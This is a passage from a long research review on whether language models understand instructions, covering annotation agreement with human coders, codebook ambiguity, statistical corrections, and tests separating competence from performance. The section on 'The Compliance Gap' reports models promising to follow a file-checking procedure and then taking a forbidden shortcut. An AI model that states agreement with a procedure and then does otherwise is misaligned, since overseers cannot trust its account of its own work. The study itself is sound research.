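$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The table divides the studies by how well the three people agreed. The ranges leave out Mistral 7B, which did worse than the other models.

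| | Seven studies with higher human agreement | Seven studies with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between each model and the people | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models' agreement with one person when the other two agreed | 89% | 81% |
| Models' agreement with one person when the other two disagreed | 66% | 65% |

The models agreed with people roughly as often as people agreed with each other, and most of them did better than the 165 crowdworkers who labelled a selection of the same texts. The models disagreed among themselves mainly on texts that people also disagreed about. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of what researchers count as model error comes from ambiguity in the texts or the codebook.

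In one study, researchers rewrote a vague codebook with clearer rules, and alpha among the three human annotators rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several of the newer models then reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the annotators. This suggests that those models applied the new rules, although their agreement with the annotators would also have risen if the annotators alone had become more consistent. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the rewritten codebook, which was longer.

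### Whether the studies conflict

These results differ from the earlier ones partly because some of the models are newer. Halterman and Keith tested models from 2024 or earlier, and He and colleagues tested models of similar size. Of the thirteen models Nakamura and colleagues tested, six were proprietary models released between October 2025 and April 2026. *Much Ado about Prompting*, a study of messages written in experiments, also found that larger models make better use of detailed instructions. With codebooks as prompts, the models in that study agreed with human annotators on 82% to 88% of labels.

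But Llama 3.1 8B was tested in both studies. It scored 19% on the manifestos in one, yet agreed with people about as well as most of the other models did in the other. The difference between the tasks must explain much of this gap. Deciding whether a text is about taxes is easier than choosing among 142 policy categories, and a codebook's definition of that topic will rarely differ from the background concept. Nakamura and colleagues had to reconstruct most of their codebooks from published articles, so these may have contained fewer unusual rules than the originals, though a check with three original codebooks gave similar results.

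The studies also measured different things. Agreement with people doesn't show that a model is using the codebook, because both may rely on the everyday meaning of a word. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (Pita, 2026) makes the more general point that a model that agrees with human coders is reliable, but may have reached the same codes through something that merely tends to accompany the concept.

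The human benchmark was also low, with an alpha of 0.61. The coders had no training or practice round, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably do better. A misreading would show up most clearly where two people agreed and a model still differed from the third person, which happened 11% of the time in the studies with higher agreement. Some of those cases will be the third person's mistakes, and the averages don't separate them from the model's.

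Both sets of findings can be true, because a model can label most texts as people would and still make little use of an unusual definition. Size alone doesn't remove the problem. In Mishra and colleagues' test, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 also followed the original labels more often than the rearranged definitions. These studies don't test the strongest models on real definitions that conflict. A researcher could give GPT-5.5 the ACLED and Crowd Counting Consortium definitions in turn, with reports of violent protests, online protests and rallies, and check whether the labels change as they should. Trained coders could do the same task for comparison.

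### Faults in the codebook and in the human labels

An apparent misreading may not be the model's fault. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, propose reading a handful of texts for each common error and deciding between four explanations:

- The rule is clear and the model broke it.
- The human label is wrong, or similar texts have different labels.
- The codebook is vague or contradicts itself in a way that a rewording can fix.
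- The codebook doesn't settle the case, and only a new rule would.

They applied this to BFRS with Llama 3.3 70B. The model recognised only 42% of the reports that belonged under OTHER and labelled another 30% ASSASSINATION. These errors came largely from the codebook. It defined an assassination as a deliberate killing of a particular person, but a clarification added that the label applies when someone finds a body with bullet wounds, so a model that follows the clarification will label some unexplained killings as assassinations.

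Tai and Li rewrote the two entries so that ASSASSINATION requires evidence of deliberate targeting. On new texts, the F1 for OTHER rose from 42.9% to 53.5%. The F1 for RIOT also rose, from 72.5% to 77.1%, although they hadn't changed its entry.

A fault like this one is easy to miss in an overall score. OTHER makes up 6.5% of the BFRS corpus, so a drop in its F1 from 100% to 40% would lower the average F1, weighted by label frequency, by less than 4 points.

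The problem in another BFRS category, government attacks on civilians, was that human coders had given different labels to nearly identical reports of security forces destroying the houses of suspected militants. Tai and Li left the codebook entry unchanged, because rewording it to fit inconsistent labels would have raised the score without improving the measurement. Mishra and colleagues found identical texts with conflicting labels in all three training sets, including 40 in CCC.

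Sometimes the written codebook leaves out what the original coders knew. In Tai and Li's other example, coders sorted statements about European summits by whether the speaker claimed credit, shared it, blamed someone or only described events. The original coders reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training and revision, but independent coders who had only the published codebook, as a model would, reached about 0.43. The codebook listed "must" and "should" statements as descriptive, for instance, but elsewhere allowed speakers to claim credit for future actions.

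Wording that works better for one model doesn't always work better for another. Tai and Li revised the same codebook based on the errors of Gemma, a Google model. The revision raised Gemma's F1 on credit-sharing by 4.4 points but lowered Llama's by 2.9. Higher scores after a revision show only that the model reproduces the human labels better. Experts on the subject still have to judge whether the new wording captures the concept.

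### What wrong labels do to later estimates

Researchers rarely stop at the labels. They use them to estimate how many people support a policy or what effect protests have on elections. If a model misreads the task, these estimates will usually be biased, but a random sample of correct hand labels can repair them. Halterman and Keith recommend a method called *prediction-powered inference*. For the share of posts that support the congestion charge, it gives

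$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_j) - y_j\bigr)$$

Here $f(x)$ is 1 if the model labels post $x$ "support" and 0 otherwise, $y$ is the hand label coded the same way, $N$ is the number of posts and $n$ is the number with hand labels. The formula subtracts the second term, which measures the model's average error.

Suppose a model judges tone instead of support, and labels 35% of 10,000 posts "support". In a random sample of 500 of those posts, the model applies the label to 33%, while human coders apply it to 45%. The model's figure for the sample is 12 points too low, so the corrected estimate for all the posts is 47%. This correction works however badly the model misreads the instruction, provided that the human coders' labels are right.

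A misreading still has a cost, because it makes the estimate less precise. The 95% interval is

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{f-y}^2}{n}}$$

where $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the model's labels and $\sigma_{f-y}^2$ is the variance of its errors. If the model and the people disagree on 30% of the sample, the margin is about 4.8 points either way. The 500 hand labels on their own would give a margin of 4.4 points, so the model's 10,000 labels have made the estimate slightly worse. With disagreement on 10% of the posts and a net error of 4 points, the margin would be about 2.9.

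The correction fails when the hand labels share the error. Halterman and Keith simulated a study in which peaceful protests slightly raise some outcome and violent ones strongly lower it. The researcher wants to estimate the effect of peaceful protests, but one version of the codebook doesn't mention violence. In each of 250 runs, they generated 10,000 model labels with random errors and 1,000 hand labels that followed the codebook perfectly, then applied a related correction. The estimates centred on the true effect when the codebook was complete, but were always biased when it was incomplete. A more accurate model made the estimates from the complete codebook more precise, but didn't remove the bias from the incomplete one.

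This result follows from the set-up, since combining events with opposite effects distorts the estimate. In a real study, the size of the bias would depend on how common violent protests are and how much their effects differ from those of other protests.

Some texts will remain ambiguous under any codebook, and for these Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. If 40% of posts clearly support the charge and another 10% could be read either way, support lies between 40% and 50%. To find the ambiguous posts in a large collection, they use disagreement among several models and adjust the result with a random sample that a person has reviewed for ambiguity. In its basic form, the method assumes that the clear posts are labeled correctly. If every model mistakes the angry supporters for opponents, those posts count as clear because the models agree, and the true share can lie outside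 the range.

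## Tests that separate understanding a task from performing it

A model that labels angry supporters of the congestion charge as opponents may still explain, when asked, that "support" refers to the author's position and that tone doesn't matter. The explanation is correct, but it is weak evidence that the model will label posts that way. Its training text presumably contains many explanations of the difference between stance and sentiment, and the model can produce another one without judging any post. Similarly, the Qwen3-8B agent wrote that two cellphones belonged in the safe, then put one in a drawer.

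A wrong label is also weak evidence that the model misunderstood the task. The model may have identified the right task but lacked the skill to do it, or lost track of it partway through a long batch. Cognitive scientists call an underlying ability *competence* and the behaviour on a particular test *performance*. To find out whether a bad score comes from misunderstanding the task or from failing to carry it out, researchers need tests that measure the two separately.

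### Following the wrong rule in a memory task

In the *n-back* task, a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter *n* steps earlier. Psychologists use it to measure working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Gong and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 did much worse on 2-back and 3-back than on 1-back, and concluded that it had a memory limit of about three items, similar to people's. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) tested another explanation, that low-scoring models were doing a different task.

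The table shows the correct answers under two rules for the sequence t, k, t, m, m, in the format the models had to use.

| Letter shown | 1-back answer | 2-back answer |
|---|---|---|
| t | t and none are different | t and none are different |
| k | k and t are different | k and none are different |
| t | t and k are different | t and t are identical |
| m | m and t are different | m and k are different |
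| m | m and m are identical | m and t are different |

For the fourth letter, both rules give the verdict "different", but the answers name different earlier letters. Hu and Lewis therefore mostly scored the named letter. A model that ignored the earlier letters and always answered "different" would also have got two thirds of the verdicts right, because only 8 of the 24 letters in each test sequence matched.

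The study tested eight models on 50 sequences per task. Each test began with the instructions and a complete worked example. All eight gave the right letter every time on 1-back, but their results fell into three groups on the harder versions.

To see which rule a model favoured, Hu and Lewis gave it the instructions for one task and measured how probable it found the answers to another. In symbols, the score is roughly

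$$P_{n,m} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(x_{i-m} \mid I_n, c_i)$$

where $I_n$ stands for the *n*-back instructions, $x_{i-m}$ is the letter *m* steps before letter $i$, $c_i$ is the text up to that point and $T$ is the number of letters. If $P_{2,1}$ is higher than $P_{2,2}$, the model favours 1-back answers despite its 2-back instructions. In the table, the accuracies cover every model in the group, while the last two columns come from one model per group (Qwen 1.5 14B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B).

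| Models | Right letter, 2-back (%) | Right letter, 3-back (%) | Favoured rule under 2-back instructions alone | Favoured rule with a worked example added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B and 32B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | 9–15 | 8–22 | 1-back | 1-back |
| Gemma 2 27B, GPT-3.5 | 51–57 | 36–43 | 1-back | 2-back |
| Qwen 2 72B, Llama 3.1 70B | 81–99 | 84–93 | 2-back | 2-back |

Qwen 1.5 14B misunderstood the 2-back task throughout. It almost always named the previous letter instead of the one two back, and we would conclude that a person who did this had misunderstood the instructions. This is better evidence of a misreading than most of the stance studies offer, because the wrong letter indicates which rule the model followed.

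A model that couldn't find the letter two steps back might name the nearest one instead. Hu and Lewis checked this by giving Qwen sequences of only four letters and correcting its mistakes after each sequence. In ten attempts, Qwen never got two sequences in a row right, although remembering four letters is easy. But not all its answers were 1-back. In the published 2-back dialogue, its last answer is correct whenever the second letter returns at the end of the sequence, perhaps because it copied the pattern from an earlier example.

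Changing the answer format helped much more. Even the weakest group of models improved a great deal when they had to list the current letter, the letter one back and the letter two back before answering. These models evidently had the necessary skill. The new format could have made the task clearer, or it could have made it easier. Hu and Lewis set the result aside because people doing the task would have no time to recite the letters.

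Gemma 2 27B failed for a different reason. With a worked example, it started on the correct 2-back rule, but about halfway through the sequence its answers fitted 1-back more often. When the researchers filled its history with 1-back answers, it gave more of them. Its average score of 57% therefore doesn't show that it read the task correctly at first. The same may be true of GPT-3.5, whose scores were similar, but the published analysis of probabilities and drift uses Gemma.

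Llama 3.1 70B understood the task from the instructions alone. Hu and Lewis also tested it on versions up to 10-back, where it named the right letter only 57% of the time. Yet from 1-back to 9-back, it gave the highest probability to answers that fit the correct rule, and less to answers that fit rules further from it. Many of its errors therefore occurred even though it had understood the task. When it worked through examples of the easier versions first, its 10-back score rose to 72%.

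### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Teachers often accept a good definition as a sign that a student understands a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works for people but may not work for models. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few questions are enough to reveal a mistake. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give that wrong definition and write haikus that follow it.

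They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function $f$ that sorts examples and statements into valid and invalid ones, with $f^*$ as the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions, $S$, that a person can answer correctly only by having the correct interpretation. A model has *potemkin understanding* if

$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \quad \text{but} \quad f \neq f^*$$

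Potemkin understanding is named after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it said that the word didn't rhyme.

In the main experiment, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to classify examples of the concepts, write their own, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. The *potemkin rate* is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. For classification, where guessing would be right half the time, Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that a score of 1 matches random guessing.

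They also measured *incoherence* by asking a model to write an example or a non-example of a concept and then asking it, in a separate conversation, whether what it wrote was an example of that concept. This score is doubled too.

| Model | Classify | Write | Edit | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
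| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| All models | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

The classification figures are doubled, so they look worse than they are. A rate of 0.55 means that about 27% of the answers were wrong, which is still a lot for models that had just defined the concept.

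Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the models represent the same concept in conflicting ways. This fits the results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose answers often contradicted their own examples. It doesn't explain the errors of DeepSeek-R1, whose answers hardly ever contradicted its own examples but which misapplied concepts about as often as the others.

The paper answers two objections. The first is that asking for one definition is not enough, because a good teacher would also want to see the student use the concept. The researchers therefore ran a simulation in which a model passed the keystone only if it also made some correct classifications. Models that passed this stricter test did only slightly better on further questions.

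The second objection is that people might fail these tasks too. The paper answers it only with examples of mistakes that the researchers think no one who understood the concept would make. This is the weaker answer, because some of the tasks look hard. In one, the models had to spot psychological biases in Reddit posts that behavioural scientists had labelled. A person could define the sunk cost fallacy correctly and still disagree with the experts about a particular post.

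A second test needed no human labels. After answering an exam question correctly, a model wrote five related questions, answered them, and graded its answers. It also graded answers that it had deliberately made slightly wrong. The average rate was 0.62, again doubled, so about 31% of the grades were not the expected ones. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because a model may also approve a wrong answer of its own. But the method also counts it as a conceptual failure when a model fails to make an answer wrong as asked and then correctly approves it.

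### Right answers from unintended rules

The opposite problem arises when a model gets the right answer by a rule the test's designers didn't intend. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) looks for this in ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple ideas such as "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

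The researchers asked OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve a new grid and state the rule in words. They judged whether the rule was the intended one, an unintended one that also fitted the examples, or one that didn't fit. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the shapes by size, broke ties by their colour numbers, and removed the first two. This worked on the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, Claude gave an equally odd rule, but it happened to produce the right answer.

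The models received the grids as images or as text with a number for each colour. The table gives percentages for medium reasoning effort with access to Python. The second column of figures counts intended rules whether or not the grid was right, and is partly calculated from the published shares.

| Solver and input | Correct grid | Intended rule, all puzzles | Correct grids: intended rule | Correct grids: unintended rule | Correct grids: rule didn't fit |
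|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 57 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 |
| o3, image | 29.2 | 40 | 70.0 | 19.3 | 10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0 | 57 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, image | 6.9 | 14 | 57.6 | 6.1 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4 | 46 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, image | 5.8 | 24 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 17.9 |
| People, image | 73.0 | not known | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 |

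When the models received the tasks as text, between 19% and 27% of their correct grids came with an unintended or ill-fitting rule, compared with about 7% of people's correct grids. For another 19% of people's correct grids, the rule was missing or too unclear to judge. Excluding those grids raises the human figure to about 9%.

With images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. One reason is that they often couldn't read the grid's size from the picture. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can overestimate competence with text and underestimate it with images. The conclusion about text holds for o3 and Gemini, but Claude stated the intended rule slightly more often than it solved the puzzle with text. The shares for correct grids from images are also uncertain for Claude and Gemini, which solved only about 30 puzzles each.

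The rule a model states may not be the one it used to produce the grid. The grid matched the rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, but a model could have found the grid some other way and then written a rule to fit it. The models also did not have fixed strategies. In repeated runs on 48 puzzles, a model's rules fell into the same category in all three runs only about 55% of the time.

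The comparison with people is uneven because the people saw images, while the model received numbers. Rules about sorting and counting are easier to find in numbers, and people might have used such rules too if they had received the text version. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They also don't call the unintended rules wrong, since these rules fit everything the model had seen. Because the examples allow several readings, the puzzles show which one a model adopts and are not evidence that it misread a clear instruction.

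### Promising one procedure and following another

An instruction can specify how to do a job as well as what to produce. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, compared six models' statements about their procedure with logs of their actions. The instructions required checking 50 files one at a time, but the models also had a tool that could read them all at once. Shin defines the gap as the share of sessions with a stated agreement to follow the procedure minus the share in which the model followed it. Under the default wording, Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of 100 percentage points, with stated agreement in all ten sessions and compliance in none.

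None of the six models complied under the default wording, but this result depends heavily on that wording, which the paper lists as "check these files". When "do NOT batch read" was added, compliance rose to between 90% and 100% for four of the models, including Claude. It was 10% for Llama 3.3 70B and stayed at zero for GPT-4o, and these low rates are harder to attribute to an unclear request.

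Compliance also varied with the type of task. The models recorded reasons for their decisions 97% of the time when told to, but followed the order "scan for personal data, mask it, then analyse" only 4% of the time. Shin attributes the difference to training that rewards helpful text without checking what procedure the model followed. The results fit this explanation, but the experiments didn't test it by varying the training reward.

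Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for most of the file-reading failures. When Shin removed the batch tool, compliance rose from 0% to 75%, and under the default wording a single correction was enough to get compliance in all 30 sessions. The models could follow the procedure and described it correctly when they promised to follow it, but they didn't follow it while a shortcut was available.

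A majority of nine raters who saw only the text of the replies recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the model had complied. Shin also proves that no reader could fully recover the behaviour from the text, but the proof concerns only the part of the behaviour that the text doesn't predict. How large that part is remains an empirical question.

### Picking the instruction that fits a response

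Another way to test whether a model understands instructions is to reverse the task. *Find the Intention of Instruction* (Moon, Seo and colleagues, 2024) presents IoInst, a benchmark in which a model sees a response and four instructions and has to pick the instruction that the response answers. The model can fail by picking the wrong instruction or by not picking one at all, for instance by writing the poem that one of the four requests.

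The three wrong options were either random, similar in meaning, or identical to the right one except for a detail such as a word limit. In each cell below, the first figure is the percentage of items on which the model picked one of the four options, and the second is the percentage of those picks that were correct.

| Model | Random options | Similar options | Options differing in a detail |
|---|---|---|---|
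| GPT-4o | 95.8 / 99.5 | 96.3 / 95.8 | 97.9 / 49.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.8 / 94.3 | 83.9 / 83.6 | 85.4 / 33.6 |
| Gemma 7B | 70.7 / 74.2 | 65.4 / 75.6 | 72.6 / 70.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.3 / 89.4 | 56.9 / 84.2 | 31.1 / 36.3 |

With random options, Mistral 7B was right only 48% of the time overall, mostly because it failed to pick an option. When it did pick one, it usually matched the response to the right instruction, which is why overall accuracy needs to be separated from accuracy when the model picks an option.

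The last column is harder to interpret. GPT-4o drops from near-perfect scores to 49.8%, where guessing would give 25%. But many of these options differ in the number of words or sentences they ask for, and a model that miscounts will choose wrongly even if it knows what a word limit is. GPT-4o's high scores in the first two columns may also be partly due to how the test was made. Moon and colleagues reviewed the items that GPT-4o got wrong and replaced faulty options, but they did not do this for any other model's errors.

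Robots allow a more direct separation, because an observer can see which object a robot reaches for. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie et al., 2026) tested nine policies, which are programs that turn camera images and an instruction into movements, in scenes where several tasks were possible. An *intent score* measures whether the policy goes for the right object or step, and an *execution score* measures whether it completes the step. On instructions about spatial relations, the policy π0.5's intent score fell from 99.1% in familiar layouts to 45.5% after the researchers swapped the objects' positions. Its execution score fell from 98.5% to 43.8%, so nearly all of the loss came from choosing the wrong target. The policy did use language, since its intent score averaged 55.7% across all tests with instructions and 12.3% with empty ones. The researchers had fine-tuned every policy on the familiar layouts,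 which may have taught the policies to associate phrases with places.

### From the gaps to "no real understanding"

Some people conclude from results like these that language models don't understand anything they are told. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Anyone who understands a task or concept can apply it as well as state it.
2. Language models often state a task or concept correctly and then misapply it.
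3. These failures don't have some other cause, such as a missing skill, a lost thread or an available shortcut.

If all three are true, the models didn't understand what they stated.

The second premise has good support for the models tested, but none of these six papers reports results for a current frontier language model. Hu and Lewis used GPT-3.5 and open models from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest model that Moon and colleagues tested was GPT-4o. Mancoridis and colleagues tested models up to DeepSeek-R1 and, in the automatic tests, o3-mini. Beger and colleagues used o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Shin used Claude Sonnet 4 and models of similar age or older. The systems in RoboFollow control robots. The experiments with language agents included a much newer model, GPT-5.6-Sol, which guessed missing details instead of asking for them, but they didn't compare what it could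 state with what it did.

The third premise is the weakest. Gemma lost track of a rule it had followed at first, o3 had trouble reading images, and Claude took a shortcut, but none of them failed because it misunderstood the task. Outputs alone often leave several possible causes, and signals inside a model might help to identify the right one. The n-back study comes closest to ruling out the alternatives, but its conclusion applies only to particular models on one task, and Llama 3.1 70B passed the same test.

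A common reply to the first premise is that people also misapply rules they can state. Shin cites a gap of roughly 47% between what people intend and what they do, and one of 96.5 percentage points in audits of surgical checklists. Few people would infer from the second gap that surgical teams don't understand the checklist. The formal definition of potemkin understanding is even stricter. A single wrong answer makes $f$ differ from $f^*$, so a poet who miscounts the syllables in one line would not count as understanding haikus.

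Mancoridis and colleagues would answer that the pattern of errors is what matters. They hold that no person would explain a rhyme scheme, break it and then recognise the mistake. That seems too strong, since someone writing verse in a hurry may do this. But people probably don't fail so often on simple cases right after giving a correct definition. Some evidence supports a difference in degree. People used unintended rules less often than models on ConceptARC, and they followed misleading prompts more faithfully than most of the older models.

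Mancoridis and colleagues also draw a narrower conclusion, that a test which reveals understanding in people may not reveal it in models. This conclusion requires only that models can pass the test and then fail at tasks that people who passed it would manage. The study lacks a human control group. If people who had defined the same 32 concepts correctly then classified, wrote and edited the same examples, comparing their error rates with the models' 27% to 40% would show how much of the models' error is peculiar to them.

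## How a rival reading can win inside the model

A wrong label can show which task a model performed, but not why. Part of the reason may be that some tasks are far more common in training than others, so a model could perform a familiar task even when the instruction's wording fits another task better.

### Inferring the task from its description

Suppose a model weighs how well each possible task fits the instruction against how common that task is. For a task $t$ and an instruction $I$, Bayes' rule gives

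$$p(t \mid I) = \frac{p(I \mid t)\,p(t)}{\sum_{t'} p(I \mid t')\,p(t')}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the task prior, the probability of task $t$ before the model has read anything. The other factor, $p(I \mid t)$, is the probability that someone who wanted task $t$ would write the instruction $I$.

As an invented example, suppose that people who want stance labels are three times as likely to write "Does this text support the congestion charge?" as people who want sentiment labels. But suppose also that sentiment prompts were six times as common as stance prompts in training. Then

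$$\frac{p(\text{stance} \mid I)}{p(\text{sentiment} \mid I)} = 3 \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Sentiment wins by two to one, although the words fit stance better. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of each label $y$ for a post $x$ is a mixture of what the two tasks would give:

$$p(y \mid I, x) = \sum_t p(y \mid t, x)\,p(t \mid I)$$

For the post by the angry supporter of the charge, a model that can do both tasks perfectly would give "oppose" a probability of two thirds and "support" one third. A researcher who takes the most probable label would get "oppose" for every such post. A moderate preference for one task can therefore look like a complete misreading. On the post about the birds, "support" is the right label for both tasks, so the preference has no visible effect.

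Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how much more likely it is under one task than the other. If the researcher adds the angry post as a demonstration, labelled "support", that label might be ten times as likely under stance as under sentiment. The odds of stance over sentiment would then rise from 1:2 to 5:1. Adding the post about the birds would leave them at 1:2, because its label is equally likely under both tasks. On this account, one demonstration on which the tasks disagree can do more to fix a prompt than a dozen on which they agree.

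In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed an account of this kind for demonstrations. They assumed that every training document follows a hidden *concept*. Wikipedia biographies, for instance, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that has learned to infer such patterns can read "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

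They proved that if the intended concept is distinct enough from the others, the predictions become as good as possible with enough demonstrations. Small models trained on artificial data mostly behaved as the theory predicts. However, the proof assumes that a model exactly reproduces the distribution of its training text. The theory also does not explain why larger models learned better from demonstrations even when they predicted the training text no better than smaller ones.

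A test on ordinary language models came later, from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of how a certain persona, such as a narcissist, would answer yes-or-no questions. In logarithms, the evidence for a persona $c$ over its absence $c'$ adds up:

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

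where $x$ stands for the examples. The model's answers changed slowly at first, then abruptly, then levelled off, which fits the formula if each new example adds a little less evidence than the last. Bigelow and colleagues also used *activation steering*, which adds a fixed direction to the model's internal numbers to push it towards the persona. They treated steering as a change to the prior. It moved the abrupt switch to a smaller or larger number of examples, and their predictions for steering strengths that they had held out correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

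Both studies are about demonstrations, so applying the formula to an instruction in words goes beyond what they cover. GPT-3 favored sentiment over topic when its demonstrations fitted both. A high prior for sentiment would produce this result, but the result doesn't show that a prior was the cause.

The account has other gaps. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) lists two open problems: how a model acquires concepts from its training text, and how demonstrations pick out the right one. The formula is also too easy to fit to a misreading after the fact, because a high enough prior can explain any wrong task. A fair test would estimate the prior from some prompts and predict the errors on others, as Bigelow and colleagues did for personas.

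Some failures still don't fit this explanation well. Farajidizaji and Raina say a model that keeps giving its usual answer is falling back on "a learned task prior". But an instruction to give the *opposite* label hardly fits the ordinary sentiment task, so the prior would have to be enormous to outweigh the instruction's wording. It seems more likely that their smallest models barely used the changed wording or couldn't carry out the reversal.

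Models also use evidence less sensibly than the formula implies. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), one symbol meant "give the opposites of these words" and another meant "swap their order". Queries with both symbols required both operations. Models gave only the opposites more often as the prompt included more examples of that operation alone, roughly in proportion to their number. Counting examples is reasonable when the query could belong to either task, but here the symbols in the query showed which task was required, and ideal Bayesian inference would have given them far more weight.

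### Attention heads that carry a word for the task

A model could behave as the formula describes without computing any of its terms. To see what happens inside the model, researchers have looked at *attention heads*, components in each layer that move information from one position in the text to another.

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the researchers translated the output of each head into words. A model's last step turns a list of numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Applying that step directly to a single head's output gives the tokens that this output most favours. For some heads, these tokens named the task. Here are examples from two heads in Llama 3.1 8B:

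| Prompt | Head | Words from its output |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital city of Japan is" | layer 16, head 25 | cities, towns |
| "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:" | layer 16, head 25 | cities, towns |
| "The company that produces Mini E is" | layer 16, head 25 | companies, firms |
| "The antonym of push is" | layer 13, head 22 | opposite, reverse |

Yang and colleagues call these *lexical task heads*. A head qualifies for a prompt if at least one of its top ten tokens is on a list of words describing the task. It qualifies for a style of prompt, such as instructions, if it qualifies for at least 10% of the prompts in that style. On average across 17 simple tasks, instructions and demonstrations shared 73% of their lexical task heads.

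Other heads, which the researchers call *retrieval heads*, produce the answer tokens, such as "Tokyo". The lexical task heads seem to influence which fact about Japan the retrieval heads bring up.

Yang and colleagues used *activation patching* to test whether the heads matter. They recorded the heads' average output on prompts that stated the task, then inserted it while the model processed a bare prompt such as "Japan:". This recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Outputs recorded from instructions and from demonstrations had similar effects, but outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not. The heads' output is therefore specific to the task, but for some tasks it accounts for only a small part of the model's performance.

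The same heads help explain why equivalent prompts can give such different results. Accuracy on antonyms varied by up to a factor of four between prompts. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more lexical task heads, and activated them more strongly. When the researchers raised the activity of the right heads on failed prompts, some answers became correct and more retrieval heads produced the right word. The congestion charge prompt could therefore fail without any rival reading, if its wording activated the heads for the stance task too weakly.

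Other failures involve a competing task. One prompt read "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The intended task was to name the producer, which for the car in *The Blues Brothers* is Dodge. But North Korea is both the producer of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country of origin. The model answered "America". Prompts with the missile activated fewer heads for "producer", and activated them more weakly, than prompts with only clear examples, such as "Gmail: Google". Heads for "country" were more active. A second task, with lists of numbers, gave a similar result.

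This is the closest these studies come to showing a rival reading win. However, the ambiguity was in a demonstration rather than an instruction, and North Korea fits both tasks, so the model hadn't misread anything clear. The researchers also only measured the competing heads in this comparison. To show that those heads caused the wrong answer, they would have to suppress them and see whether "Dodge" returned. Yang and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

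The method would be harder to apply to "support". The words for naming a capital and naming a currency barely overlap, but "opinion", "attitude" and "positive" could each describe either stance or sentiment. A head whose output translates to "opinion" could belong to both lists, so the researcher might have to compare the numbers instead of the words.

### Different heads for instructions and demonstrations

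*Function vectors* avoid the need for words. A function vector is a list of numbers that makes a model perform a task when the researcher adds it to the model's internal state. Todd and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 for demonstrations, and Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended it to instructions. It has four steps:

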